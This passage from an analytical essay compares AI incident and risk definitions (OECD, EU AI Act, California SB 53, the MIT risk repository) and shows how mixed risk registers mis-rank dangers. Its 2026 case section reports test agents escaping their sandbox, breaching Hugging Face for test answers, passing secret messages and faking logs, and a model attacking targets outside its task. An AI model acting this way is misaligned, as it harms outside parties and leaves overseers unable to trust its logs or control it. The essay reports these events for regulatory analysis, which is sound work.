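"Harm" has a similar problem, because an annex to the 2024 paper uses it for both potential and actual harm, so a risk of harm counts as a harm. The annex's example of a severity scale runs from "hazard" through "incident" and "serious incident" to "catastrophe". This order suggests that a hazard is a mild incident, even though a serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a disaster. Whether harm has occurred is separate from how severe it would be, and the OECD's own five terms reflect that distinction.

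(The paper's French summary translates "hazard" as *danger*. This avoids the ambiguity of *risque*, though not the other one.)

There is a good case for putting actual and potential harm in one reporting scheme. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, for describing both incidents and hazards. They argue that countries should agree on a format now, because aligning separate national systems later would be expensive. According to *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's explanation of its terms, the definitions leave each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

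A single scheme for near misses and injuries also makes reporting easier. A hospital may discover that a patient took the wrong dose and learn only days later that it damaged her kidneys. With a single scheme, the hospital can change one field instead of closing one report and opening another. Keeping the reports together helps investigators too, because near misses and injuries often have the same causes.

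Readers can't tell from the term "AI hazard" whether anything has happened. Perset and colleagues considered criteria such as the date of occurrence, which makes sense for a near miss but not for a probability of 1 in 50,000. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collects incidents and hazards from news reports, so an article about a narrowly avoided overdose could get the same label as one in which a professor warns about overdoses. Engineers who know Guide 51 may also assume that "hazard" means what it does there.

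None of the benefits requires using the same word. A form could use the same fields for every report and still distinguish a near miss from an outdated database, so the OECD could have adopted a common scheme without the ambiguity.

### What the AI Act requires companies to report

A loose definition of an AI incident makes the entries in a database untidy, but when the definition is part of a law, it determines whether a company has to report anything to the authorities.

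Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, and the deadline depends on the harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

Suppose the dosage chatbot is a high-risk system under the Act. The company would have to report a patient's death within 10 days and lasting kidney damage within 15. A day of nausea is not serious, so it probably doesn't have to be reported. Neither does a lethal dose that the patient's daughter notices before he swallows it, even though the fault in the chatbot may be the same as in the fatal case. The regulator would therefore receive no reports from a year of such near misses, even though the company would have many warnings.

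As an exception to this pattern, an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, and the definition does not require any further damage. If the company's employees secretly read patients' conversations, that could qualify, just as it could count as harm under the draft European standard.

Near misses can be left out for practical reasons, since a death is easier to establish than a narrow escape and authorities may have to read every report by hand. But Sidhu and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that reporting every incident helps authorities notice harms that look trivial individually but are severe in total. For the chatbot, requiring a report for each of the 100 dangerous answers would be excessive, since nurses, doctors and pharmacists correct most of them. It would be much easier to defend requiring reports of the few that nearly killed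 somebody.

### California's exception for deception

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of event | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| somebody gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission | yes, death or bodily injury |
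| a catastrophic risk materialises | yes |
| the developer loses control of a model | yes, death or bodily injury |
| a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring | no |

The deception in the last row must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". If it meets both conditions, the developer has to report it even if it has hurt nobody. But the developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights until somebody is injured, even if the model is the most capable in the world.

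Read literally, the deception clause defines an incident as "a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques", which is a thing, not an event, though the intended meaning is clear enough. The clause also mixes events with risks, because a dated event counts as an incident only if it provides evidence about a risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The damage must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. According to a committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025), a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

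Whether an event passes the threshold could depend on what counts as a "single incident". Suppose a model attacks 20 hospitals in one month, seriously injuring three patients at each. The attacks pass the threshold if they count as one incident with 60 injuries, but fall far short if they count as 20 incidents with three injuries each. Sidhu and colleagues point out that none of the laws they examined defines the general term "incident", and they list how to decide when one begins and ends as an open question. The OECD's phrase "series of events" would at least allow someone to group the attacks.

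Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. The law exempts these reports from California's rules on public records, so the public may never see them.

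New York's RAISE Act originally set a much higher threshold of at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The amended version adopts California's term and definition, as does Illinois's SB 315 (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Any weakness in California's wording therefore affects all three states.

### Three cases from 2026

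These differences matter for events that have already happened. In one set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment, with no real systems involved. The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the model sometimes attacked targets outside its task.

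The institute also ran tests on the live internet, where the maintainer of a software project rejected malicious code.

The July breach of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, had a real victim. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

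| Definition | Simulated attacks | Rejected code | Breach of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, "incident" | no | probably | yes |
| AI Incident Database, "issue" | arguably | no, if it is an incident | no |
| AIAAIC, "incident" | no | unclear | yes |
| OECD, "AI incident" | no | no | yes |
| OECD, "AI hazard" | yes | yes | yes, if it could lead to further harm |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | no | no | unclear |
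| SB 53 and RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" | no | probably not | unclear, though a California official said no |

The table compares only the wording of the definitions. Whether a company had a duty to report also depends on where it operated, what kind of system it was testing and which laws were in force.

The simulated attacks are evidence of a hazard in Guide 51's sense, namely the model's tendency to attack systems it was not asked to attack. The tests took place on particular days, but they are not incidents, just as a crash test is not a road accident. The OECD's term "AI hazard" also fits, because the circumstances could plausibly lead to an incident. However, the term would apply equally if the same model had nearly disabled a real hospital, so it omits the considerable difference between a simulated attack and a real near miss.

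The rejected code is a near miss if it could have harmed the project's users. CSET might disagree, since reviewing code is part of a maintainer's normal work, as checking doses is part of the nurse's. For AIAAIC, it is unclear whether a rejected contribution amounts to a disruption or a crisis. SB 53 probably does not apply, even if the code was disguised as something harmless, because its deception clause covers only models that deceive their own developer.

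Hugging Face was clearly a victim of the breach in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear what kind of harm it suffered. Guide 51's "damage to property" does not obviously cover copying a file, because the original stays intact. The OECD's definition does cover the breach, because it counts financial losses as harm to property, and Arnold and Llerena describe the attack as imposing a real cost on a company that had nothing to do with the test.

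To count as an incident under the AI Act, the breach would have to involve serious harm to property or an infringement of fundamental rights. Whether it infringed fundamental rights could depend on whether the agents took personal data. Shortly after the attack, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that it was still unclear whether they had taken customer or partner data. An unreleased model in an internal test is also not clearly one of the high-risk systems that Article 73 covers.

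The two real events would be simpler to classify using aviation's terms. By analogy, both the rejected code and the breach would be incidents, because each affected or could have affected safety and neither killed anyone.

### Did California's law cover the breach?

Nobody died or suffered a bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. Arnold and Llerena find each of its conditions uncertain.

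When they wrote in July, no public evidence showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The San Francisco news site Mission Local later wrote that an independent report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving the developer than using a software flaw does.

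The law's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena see no sign that anybody planned for an attack on an outside company. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exception is closer to the text.

The hardest condition is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider the breach a long way from an event that injures more than 50 people. A developer could also argue that better hacking skills raise the possible damage, as most improvements in a model do, but that this one event shows nothing new. But the law's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control,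 and the breach looks like a much smaller example of both. The law doesn't say how large an increase is "material", or what to compare it with.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR's findings came out later that month, so he can't have taken the published evidence about the faked logs into account. The office also told Mission Local that the law is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is true but leaves open whether this breach was reportable.

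Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the clause requires a report only once a developer knows that a model was deceptive and that catastrophic risk has increased, although the report is supposed to help the authorities find out such things. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm, and would add unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. To limit the burden, they suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, and a brief notice, with details to follow, when a company is still dealing with an emergency.

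This argument is convincing for events like the breach, which are rare and serious and which a developer would investigate anyway. It is weaker for "unexpected" behaviour in general, because developers see a lot of it in testing and would have to guess which examples the state wants. Arnold and Llerena would address this by letting an agency refine the list over time.

A broader definition alone would have revealed little about the breach, because the required report is so short. Most of the public details came from OpenAI and outside investigators it chose to admit. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to a period of 18 days, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and that they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California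 needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

OpenAI has since asked for changes to the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Because the definition uses the word "could", it would cover near misses as well as breaches, without any need to show deception or catastrophic risk. But the passage that Engadget quotes does not mention a duty to report what the monitoring finds.

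## Which of the four do published AI risk lists contain?

Anyone who defines "incident" for a law or database has to decide what kind of event counts. People who list AI risks face less pressure to decide, because the same list can include any fault, attack or injury that someone is worried about. The largest such collection is probably the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database with 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

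### How the MIT repository came about

Peter Slattery and colleagues describe the database in *The AI risk repository*, which the journal *Patterns* published in March 2026. In April 2024 they searched seven preprint collections and Scopus, an index of academic papers. They looked for documents that mentioned AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They then followed up citations, asked experts for suggestions, and copied each category and its description word for word, with the page number.

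They took their definition of risk from the Society for Risk Analysis, as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", here one associated with developing or deploying AI. The definition mentions neither severity, as Guide 51 does, nor objectives, as ISO 31000 does. Because it requires an occurrence, an overdose on the dosage chatbot's advice fits, but outdated drug data fit only if the reader adds what might happen because of them.

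Slattery and colleagues left out documents that discussed AI's impacts without naming specific risks, and documents that discussed sources of risk only in the abstract. But they applied these rules to whole documents, so many kinds of entry still got in. Their database of risks includes Steimers and Schneider's taxonomy of risk *sources*, MLCommons' *hazard* categories, and a taxonomy of AI *harms* by Abercrombie and colleagues. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) adds two taxonomies derived from *incidents*, one from 499 reports about generative AI and the other from 135 about chatbots.

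The number of entries also depends on how finely each author divided the subject. The first 43 documents supplied about 770 entries, or 18 each on average. Nine documents added in April 2025 supplied about 600, or 67 each, and the nine added that December supplied about 200, or 22 each. The total of 1,725 entries is therefore not a count of distinct dangers.

### Causes, and "hazards or harms"

When Slattery and colleagues tried to sort the entries, they found two kinds of classification in the literature. In an earlier version of the paper, they called one kind high-level categories of causes and the other "mid-level hazards or harms". Categories of the first kind, such as "diffusion of responsibility", didn't map onto narrower ones such as "misuse" or "noisy training data". They found the two kinds hard to unify and built a separate taxonomy for each.

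This was a sensible decision, but their examples don't separate causes from effects. Noisy training data cause wrong answers, yet they are grouped with hazards and harms, as is "AI is trained on limited data". The two groups seem to differ at least as much in level of detail as in their place on the harm pathway.

The Causal Taxonomy asks three questions about each entry.

| Question | Results |
|---|---|
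| Whose decision or action causes the risk? | an AI system's 42%, a human's 38%, other or unclear 20% |
| Is the outcome intended? | yes 35%, no 35%, other or unclear 30% |
| When does the risk occur? | before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other or unclear 25% |

The team could code 1,480 of the 1,725 entries in this way. They discarded 87 of the others, about 5% of the total, because these did not fit even a very broad definition of risk, although they came from published AI risk frameworks. Some of the entries that the paper quotes are also odd. One is "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", which is a quality that a developer would want.

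The questions work well for things that people do, but less well for capabilities. Of the entries on fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, the coders attributed 81% to humans and placed 94% after deployment. Of the entries on dangerous capabilities, they attributed 90% to a decision or action by an AI system and coded 70% as intentional. But the dosage chatbot can identify lethal doses whether or not it decides or does anything. The coders followed each source's presentation, and the sources presumably described what a system might do with its capabilities.

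The third question has a similar difficulty, because a pathway can begin before deployment and end after it. Suppose a developer trains the chatbot on outdated drug data and a patient takes an overdose a year later. An author could list this risk as "outdated data", which comes before deployment, or as "overdose", which comes after it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that the gap between 13% and 62% may deserve attention, since people who concentrate on deployed systems could overlook dangers in development. They may be right, but some of the gap could arise because authors prefer to name the end of a pathway.

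### The 24 subdomains, sorted

The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains, such as "misinformation" and "malicious actors & misuse", divided into 24 subdomains. The team placed 1,506 entries in it. According to the abstract of *The AI risk repository*, the taxonomy classifies risks "by their effects", but according to the main text, it classifies them by the hazards and harms involved. These descriptions conflict because a hazard is not an effect.

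The table below sorts the subdomains by what their headings and short descriptions refer to. Slattery and colleagues don't sort them this way, and another reader could reasonably classify several of them differently. Infringed rights and intangible losses count as harms here. The percentages are sums of the paper's rounded figures.

| What the heading names | Subdomains | Share of sorted entries |
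|---|---|---|
| a harm | unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; compromise of privacy; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality; loss of human agency and autonomy; increased inequality and decline in employment quality; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort; environmental harm | 25% |
| a hazard: behaviour or output | unequal performance across groups; false or misleading information; AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values; multi-agent risks | 14% |
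| a hazard: malicious use | disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 11% |
| a hazard: flaw | lack of capability or robustness | 8% |
| a hazard: capability | AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 5% |
| a hazardous situation | exposure to toxic content; overreliance and unsafe use | 12% |
| a risk source, but not itself a hazard | competitive dynamics; governance failure; lack of transparency or interpretability | 8% |
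| more than one of these | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks; cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm; power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 16% |
| none of these | AI welfare and rights | under 1% |

Hazards make up the largest group, with eight subdomains and about 38% of the sorted entries. Harms follow, with seven subdomains and 25%. No heading describes an incident, because none refers to an event on a particular date. No heading describes a risk in Guide 51's sense either, even though everything in the database is called a risk. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge they could not record likelihood or severity and recommend that somebody assess both.

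"Environmental harm" is the simplest heading to classify because it contains the word "harm", but the entries under such a heading need not be harms. One quoted entry concerns the electricity, cooling water and rare metals that generative models require, which are sources of environmental damage. The table therefore shows only what the 24 headings describe, and the 1,725 entries under them are more mixed.

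The team originally put dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals in a single subdomain. They split it in the third round of revisions because it combined what systems do with what they can do. The split made the list more precise. Stopping a model from pursuing its own goals may require changing its training, whereas restricting access may be enough to keep a dangerous capability away from criminals.

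"Governance failure" leads to harm less directly. A company may release a dangerous system that a stronger regulator would have stopped. In an assessment of the dosage chatbot, weak regulation would count as a possible safeguard failure, like the absence of a pharmacist. "Competitive dynamics" also leads to harm indirectly, through the unsafe products that companies release in a hurry.

The subdomain "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" combines a weakness with an event. An engineer can count vulnerabilities by examining the software, but has to watch the system in use to count attacks, so a single count of both would be hard to interpret.

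The name "AI welfare and rights" leaves out what might go wrong, which the description gives as people mistreating AI systems that turn out to be sentient. That would be a harm only under a definition that includes damage to the AI system. Guide 51's definition includes such damage only if the system counts as somebody's property.

The most surprising gap is ordinary bodily injury, which Guide 51 lists first in its definition of harm. The only reference to it in the headings is "mass harm". The longer descriptions do cover a patient who takes an overdose because of a chatbot's wrong answer, but her case could fit under several headings. "Lack of capability or robustness" covers the fault in the chatbot, "false or misleading information" covers the wrong answer, and "overreliance and unsafe use" covers the patient's misplaced trust. Even "exposure to toxic content" could apply, because its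 long description includes hazardous advice. Coders had to choose the single most relevant subdomain for each entry, so their choice would depend on which part of the case an author emphasised.

### The older list behind the domains

Slattery and colleagues adapted the domains in the MIT repository from *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), which researchers mostly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew up through workshops and a literature review. The taxonomy identified 21 risks in six areas. One area is called "Information Hazards", and three have "harms" in their names. The other two are "Malicious Uses" and "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion". Slattery and colleagues dropped "hazards" from the headings and kept "harms" only for the socioeconomic and environmental domain.

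In Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, an information hazard is *true* information that can cause harm when it spreads, such as a person's diagnosis or a company's trade secret. A wrong dose from the chatbot is false information, so it belongs under "Misinformation Harms", even though medical device regulators would call it an "information-related hazard".

That area contains two risks: disseminating false or misleading information, and causing material harm by doing so, for instance in medicine or law. They are a hazard and the harm it can lead to.

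Weidinger and colleagues also label each risk "observed" if there is already evidence of it in language models, or "anticipated" if there is no such evidence but the risk seems likely enough to deserve attention. The MIT team's summary of the taxonomy has 20 entries instead of 21, and marks ten as observed and ten as anticipated. These labels are useful, and many lists lack them, but they are easy to misread because we can observe only the events and conditions that bear on a risk, not the risk itself.

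In the second misinformation risk, for example, Weidinger and colleagues treat material harm as observed, although their evidence shows only the hazard and not that anybody suffered material harm. In one test they cite, medical practitioners asked a chatbot whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it replied "I think you should". In others, models couldn't reliably distinguish ethical actions from unethical ones. The researchers also give a hypothetical example of a driver in a foreign country who has an accident after reading false traffic rules.

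An earlier, longer report, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), explains the labels slightly differently. It calls a risk "anticipated" if further work is needed to show that it occurs in the real world. By that standard, the evidence from 2022 supports "observed" for the false advice but only "anticipated" for the injury.

The next version of the taxonomy, a 2023 table reproduced in *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024), labels all six areas "harm areas", including "Malicious Use". Renaming the column made the headings more consistent, but the examples were still of different kinds. The example for malicious use, that AI systems can generate deepfakes cheaply and at scale, is a capability. The example for misinformation is an incident: an AI-generated picture led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the American stock market briefly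 fell.

Weidinger and colleagues organise the text of their 2022 paper better than its headings. For each observed risk, they discuss the nature of the harm, the evidence and possible remedies separately. Some of their names for risks also describe part of a pathway, such as "Anthropomorphising systems can lead to overreliance or unsafe use". This is longer than "overreliance", but a reader learns what might cause the problem and where to intervene.

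A narrower purpose can make a list more uniform. *Safety Nudges* (2026) presents a taxonomy for warning people about problems while they are talking to a chatbot. It leaves out several items that Weidinger and colleagues include, such as lost jobs and environmental costs, because nobody can establish them from one conversation. Instead, it has finer categories for what a transcript can show, nearly all of them behaviours, including overconfidence, possible hallucination and a chatbot's false claims about its own abilities. In a field study, only 1.4% of the problems a language model identified fell under "other", so the narrower list seems to leave few gaps for this use.

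### Two government-backed lists

NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, lists twelve risks. Some are hazards, such as "confabulation" (confidently stated falsehoods) and "CBRN information or capabilities". "Environmental impacts" are outcomes. "Human-AI configuration" covers how people and systems work together, so it is closer to a hazardous situation. "Value chain and component integration" concerns parts and data from other suppliers, which can create risk even if the developer's work is faultless.

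Four of the twelve names, "data privacy", "information integrity", "information security" and "intellectual property", are things worth protecting rather than things that could go wrong. Security engineers often start with such a list of assets and then ask what could damage each one. NIST's explanations describe the possible damage, but a company that copies only the names into its risk register leaves it out. For the dosage chatbot, "data privacy" could stand for an unprotected server, an employee who reads patients' conversations or a patient whose illness has become public.

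According to *The AI risk repository*, the NIST document covers 10 of the 24 subdomains, including at least one from each of the seven domains. This is slightly above the average for the frameworks in the database. A list can therefore cover a wide range of subjects even when its entries are of very different kinds.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote with the backing of some 30 governments, has a more orderly structure at the top. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two groups describe how trouble starts, either because somebody uses a system to do damage or because the system fails without anybody intending it. The third describes effects that spread through society. The scheme can therefore count an act (a cyberattack), a flaw (a system's unreliability) and an outcome (a change in the labour market)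 all as risks. The groups can also overlap, because a malfunction can have systemic effects.

### A list with separate headings

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to separating the units. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. An appendix to its safety and security chapter has separate headings for the types, nature and sources of "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

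| Heading | What it covers | Nearest term in safety engineering |
|---|---|---|
| types of risk | risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole | what could suffer harm |
| nature of the risk | features such as how fast the effects spread and whether anyone can reverse them | aspects of severity and scale |
| sources of the risk | a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (such as its access to tools) | hazards and other risk sources |

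With this structure, the dosage chatbot's knowledge of lethal doses would go under capabilities, its tendency to invent doses under propensities, and injury to a patient under risks to health. This is only an illustration, because the chatbot is far too small for the Code to apply. A developer could easily see that training might change the propensity without removing the capability.

The separation isn't complete, because the appendix also names four specific systemic risks that every signatory has to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence and manipulation are things that people or models do. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model, so it resembles a hazardous situation. In each case, a further step has to happen before there is harm, such as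 deaths or a long power cut.

The third group of sources is also very broad. It includes the number of users and the vulnerability of the people affected, which flood researchers would call exposure and vulnerability. Neither is a hazard in Guide 51's sense, since having many users doesn't make a harmless chatbot dangerous. But both fit ISO 31000's wider term "risk source", because each can contribute to a risk in combination with something else. The Code is therefore fairly consistent if "source" is read in ISO 31000's sense, but much less so if it is read as "hazard".

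Still, these are smaller problems than having a single column. A reader who disagrees with the Code about whether the number of users is a source can move that item without changing the rest. The Code also asks companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm in a later step, so it doesn't present the list of sources as a finished assessment.

### Are mixed lists a mistake?

The best argument for a mixed list is that it helps people notice dangers they would otherwise miss. Slattery and colleagues suggest using their 24 subdomains as a checklist when reviewing a design. "Governance failure" and "environmental harm" are different kinds of thing, but that hardly matters in a checklist, since either can start a useful discussion. A team that has thought only about wrong doses may see "compromise of privacy" and realise that nobody has checked who can read the patients' conversations.

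The MIT team's results support this use. The median framework in their database covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. Only 7% of the documents mention the dangers of several AI systems interacting, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. Anyone who relies on a single framework will probably miss many risks. Removing every entry that isn't strictly a hazard would make the list tidier but would also remove some of these reminders.

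A second defence is that a review should record its sources faithfully, so if the original author called noisy data a risk, the review should list it as one. Slattery and colleagues deliberately copied the original wording and tried not to guess what the authors meant. They also kept the descriptions and page numbers, so other people can check the sources and sort the entries differently. That would be much harder if the team had silently relabelled every "risk" as a hazard or a harm.

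But neither defence makes the list a risk assessment. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) praises harm taxonomies as maps but criticises them as "too broad for individual risk assessments". False information, for example, may be a high risk when somebody asks a language model about politics and a low one when they ask for a story. The entry "false information" is the same in both cases, so an assessor has to add the use, the people exposed and the possible damage.

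Slattery and colleagues sometimes claim more for the repository than these defences support. They write that it can help regulators give precise meaning to vague references to "harm" and "risk", because it supplies 1,725 specific examples. The examples can show regulators what people worry about, but they can't define "harm" when some of them are harms, others are capabilities and others are weaknesses in the law. They also suggest that a company can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how it addresses each relevant subdomain. But the company behind the dosage chatbot could do this carefully for every one of them and still not know how many patients its wrong answers injure.

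## What goes wrong when a list mixes the four?

Mixed lists cause the most trouble when somebody scores the rows, adds up the scores and spends money on the highest-scoring rows. Suppose the maker of the dosage chatbot starts a register with four rows.

| Row | What it names |
|---|---|
| flawed training data | a source of wrong answers |
| wrong dosage answers | the hazard |
| patient overdose | the hazardous event and, as many people use the word, the injury that follows |
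| the March event | an incident, in which a patient took double her dose on 3 March and went to hospital |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that flawed data cause all the wrong answers and overdoses cause the 2 injuries a year. All four rows then belong to one pathway.

### Counting one injury three times

The risk manager asks how many injuries a year to expect from each row. The engineer in charge of the data says 2, because without the flaws there would be none. The engineer who tests the answers and the nurse who treats overdoses also say 2. Each of them is right, but they are all counting the same 2 injuries, and the manager adds the three figures and reports 6 expected injuries. If she also counts the March patient, she gets 7, which adds an injury that has already happened to a forecast.

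The manager can add rows only if no injury can belong to more than one of them. She could split the 2 injuries into 1.2 from outdated data and 0.8 from misread decimal points, as long as each injury has only one of these causes. But she can't add rows that are successive steps on the same pathway, because every injury involves all of those steps.

A list can count the same risk twice even if it doesn't score risks. *The AI risk repository* refers in one place to 1,725 "distinct risks", but it reaches that total by counting categories and sub-categories together. A document with the category "Privacy risks" and a sub-category about leaking sensitive information therefore adds two to the total, although the sub-category is part of the category.

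### Scores for different things

Many risk registers score each entry by multiplying a probability from 1 to 5 by a severity from 1 to 5. An entry such as "flawed training data" has neither until somebody decides what harm the flaws might do. If the entry doesn't include that harm, each rater has to decide alone.

Suppose Anna and Ben both rate this row. Anna reasons that the data certainly contain errors and that an error could kill somebody, so she writes 5 × 5 = 25. Ben reasons that an answer has a 1 in 50,000 chance of injuring a patient, and that the injury is usually a day of nausea, so he writes 1 × 2 = 2. They agree about every fact. The average of their scores is 13.5, which describes nothing either of them had in mind.

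The March event has already happened, so Anna gives it a 5 for probability. Ben gives it a 2, because he estimates the chance that another patient will take a double dose of the same medicine next year. A third rater might use the chance of at least one injury of any kind in a year, which is about 86%. The severity is also known only for this patient, since the next one might take a more dangerous drug.

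In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf criticises collections of AI hazards and harms partly because they don't show how the harms apply to a particular system or how likely they are. She proposes that assessors first describe the conditions in which a system should work, as engineers do for self-driving cars. She argues that without such limits, a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to assess its risk. Describing these conditions would help Anna and Ben picture the same hospital, but they would still have to agree on whether to score the nausea or the death.

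Even a familiar word like "privacy" can be ambiguous. Slattery and colleagues note that it can refer to a model leaking personal data in one framework and to freedom from government surveillance in another. When they coded the entries in their repository by cause, 136 lacked the necessary information. They discarded others, such as "Governance - Regulation", which did not explain how regulation was a risk. Researchers can leave such entries uncoded, but raters in a scoring meeting usually have to give them a number.

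### Rankings that depend on the number of rows

Double counting can change the order of the totals because real registers have more rows for some pathways than for others. If every pathway had three rows, all the totals would be three times too high, but their order would stay the same. Suppose the chatbot also overlooks dangerous combinations of medicines, causing 4 equally severe injuries a year, and this pathway has only one row.

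| Pathway | Rows | Expected injuries a year | Total in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong doses | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| dangerous combinations | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Wrong doses now rank first, although they cause only a third of the injuries. If the company divides its safety budget in proportion to the totals, it will spend 60% of the money on preventing them.

Ranking single rows instead of totals doesn't solve this. The combinations would rightly come first with 4 injuries a year, but the three rows about wrong doses would take the next three places with 2 each, pushing another pathway that causes 1.5 from third place to fifth. Splitting the painkiller scenario by brand had the opposite effect, because each brand got only a share of the injuries. Rows along a pathway each get the full number, so describing a pathway in more detail gives it more places in the top ten.

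Voting distorts the result in the opposite direction. Suppose twelve people each put one sticker next to the problem that worries them most. Eight are worried about wrong doses, but they split their stickers 3, 3 and 2 among the three rows about wrong doses. The other four choose "data leak", which wins with 4 votes.

### A long list with a missing harm

Suppose the team now adds six more rows: outdated drug data, misread decimal points, poor explainability, an untested update, a weak filter and confusing instructions. The team has considered all ten rows only as ways to cause an overdose, so the register looks more thorough than it is. A wrong dose can also be too low, and a patient who takes too little of a blood thinner may have a stroke.

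Because of this omission, the company might install a filter that blocks any dose above the recommended maximum, which would prevent many overdoses but none of the strokes. The omission also affects the estimate of 2 injuries a year, which includes only overdoses. Adding the rows correctly wouldn't correct the estimate, since nobody has counted the patients who took too little.

A list that names only harms can leave out some of their causes. A team that writes down only "overdose" may think of the chatbot's mistakes and forget about deliberate poisoning.

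Teams can look for missing harms by asking who might get hurt and how, and for missing sources by going through the data, the software and the people who use it. In a mixed list, ten entries about sources can make it look as if the team has already asked about harms.

### Safeguards that change the wrong rows

The company can afford one of two improvements. An extra pharmacist check would cut the share of wrong answers that reach patients unchecked from 20% to 5%. Cleaning the training data would halve the number of wrong answers. With the same 10% chance of injury after exposure, the check would leave

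100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 injuries a year

and cleaner data would leave

50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 injury a year

The check is therefore better. But suppose the people who update the register look at what each row names. Hiring the pharmacist doesn't fix the flawed training data or reduce the number of wrong answers the chatbot gives, so they don't change those two scores.

| | Now | Pharmacist check | Cleaner data |
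|---|---|---|---|
| Expected injuries a year | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score for "flawed training data" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Score for "wrong dosage answers" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Score for "patient overdose" | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total in the register | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |

Cleaner data lower the register's injury count by 3, and the pharmacist lowers it by 1.5. But cleaner data prevent only 1 actual injury in the hospital, while the pharmacist prevents 1.5. A manager who relied on the register would choose cleaner data, believing them twice as effective as the pharmacist when they are less effective.

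The scores would be consistent if everyone remembered that the 2 in each row stands for injuries at the end of the pathway. The pharmacist would then reduce all three scores to 0.5. But the label "flawed training data" makes people more likely to score the flaws, which the pharmacist doesn't touch. Neither safeguard changes the March event, so that row's score will never improve, however safe the chatbot becomes.

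### How people read IARC's hazard lists

Most of the evidence here that people actually make these mistakes comes from food and chemicals, where officials have had to explain the difference between hazard and risk for years.

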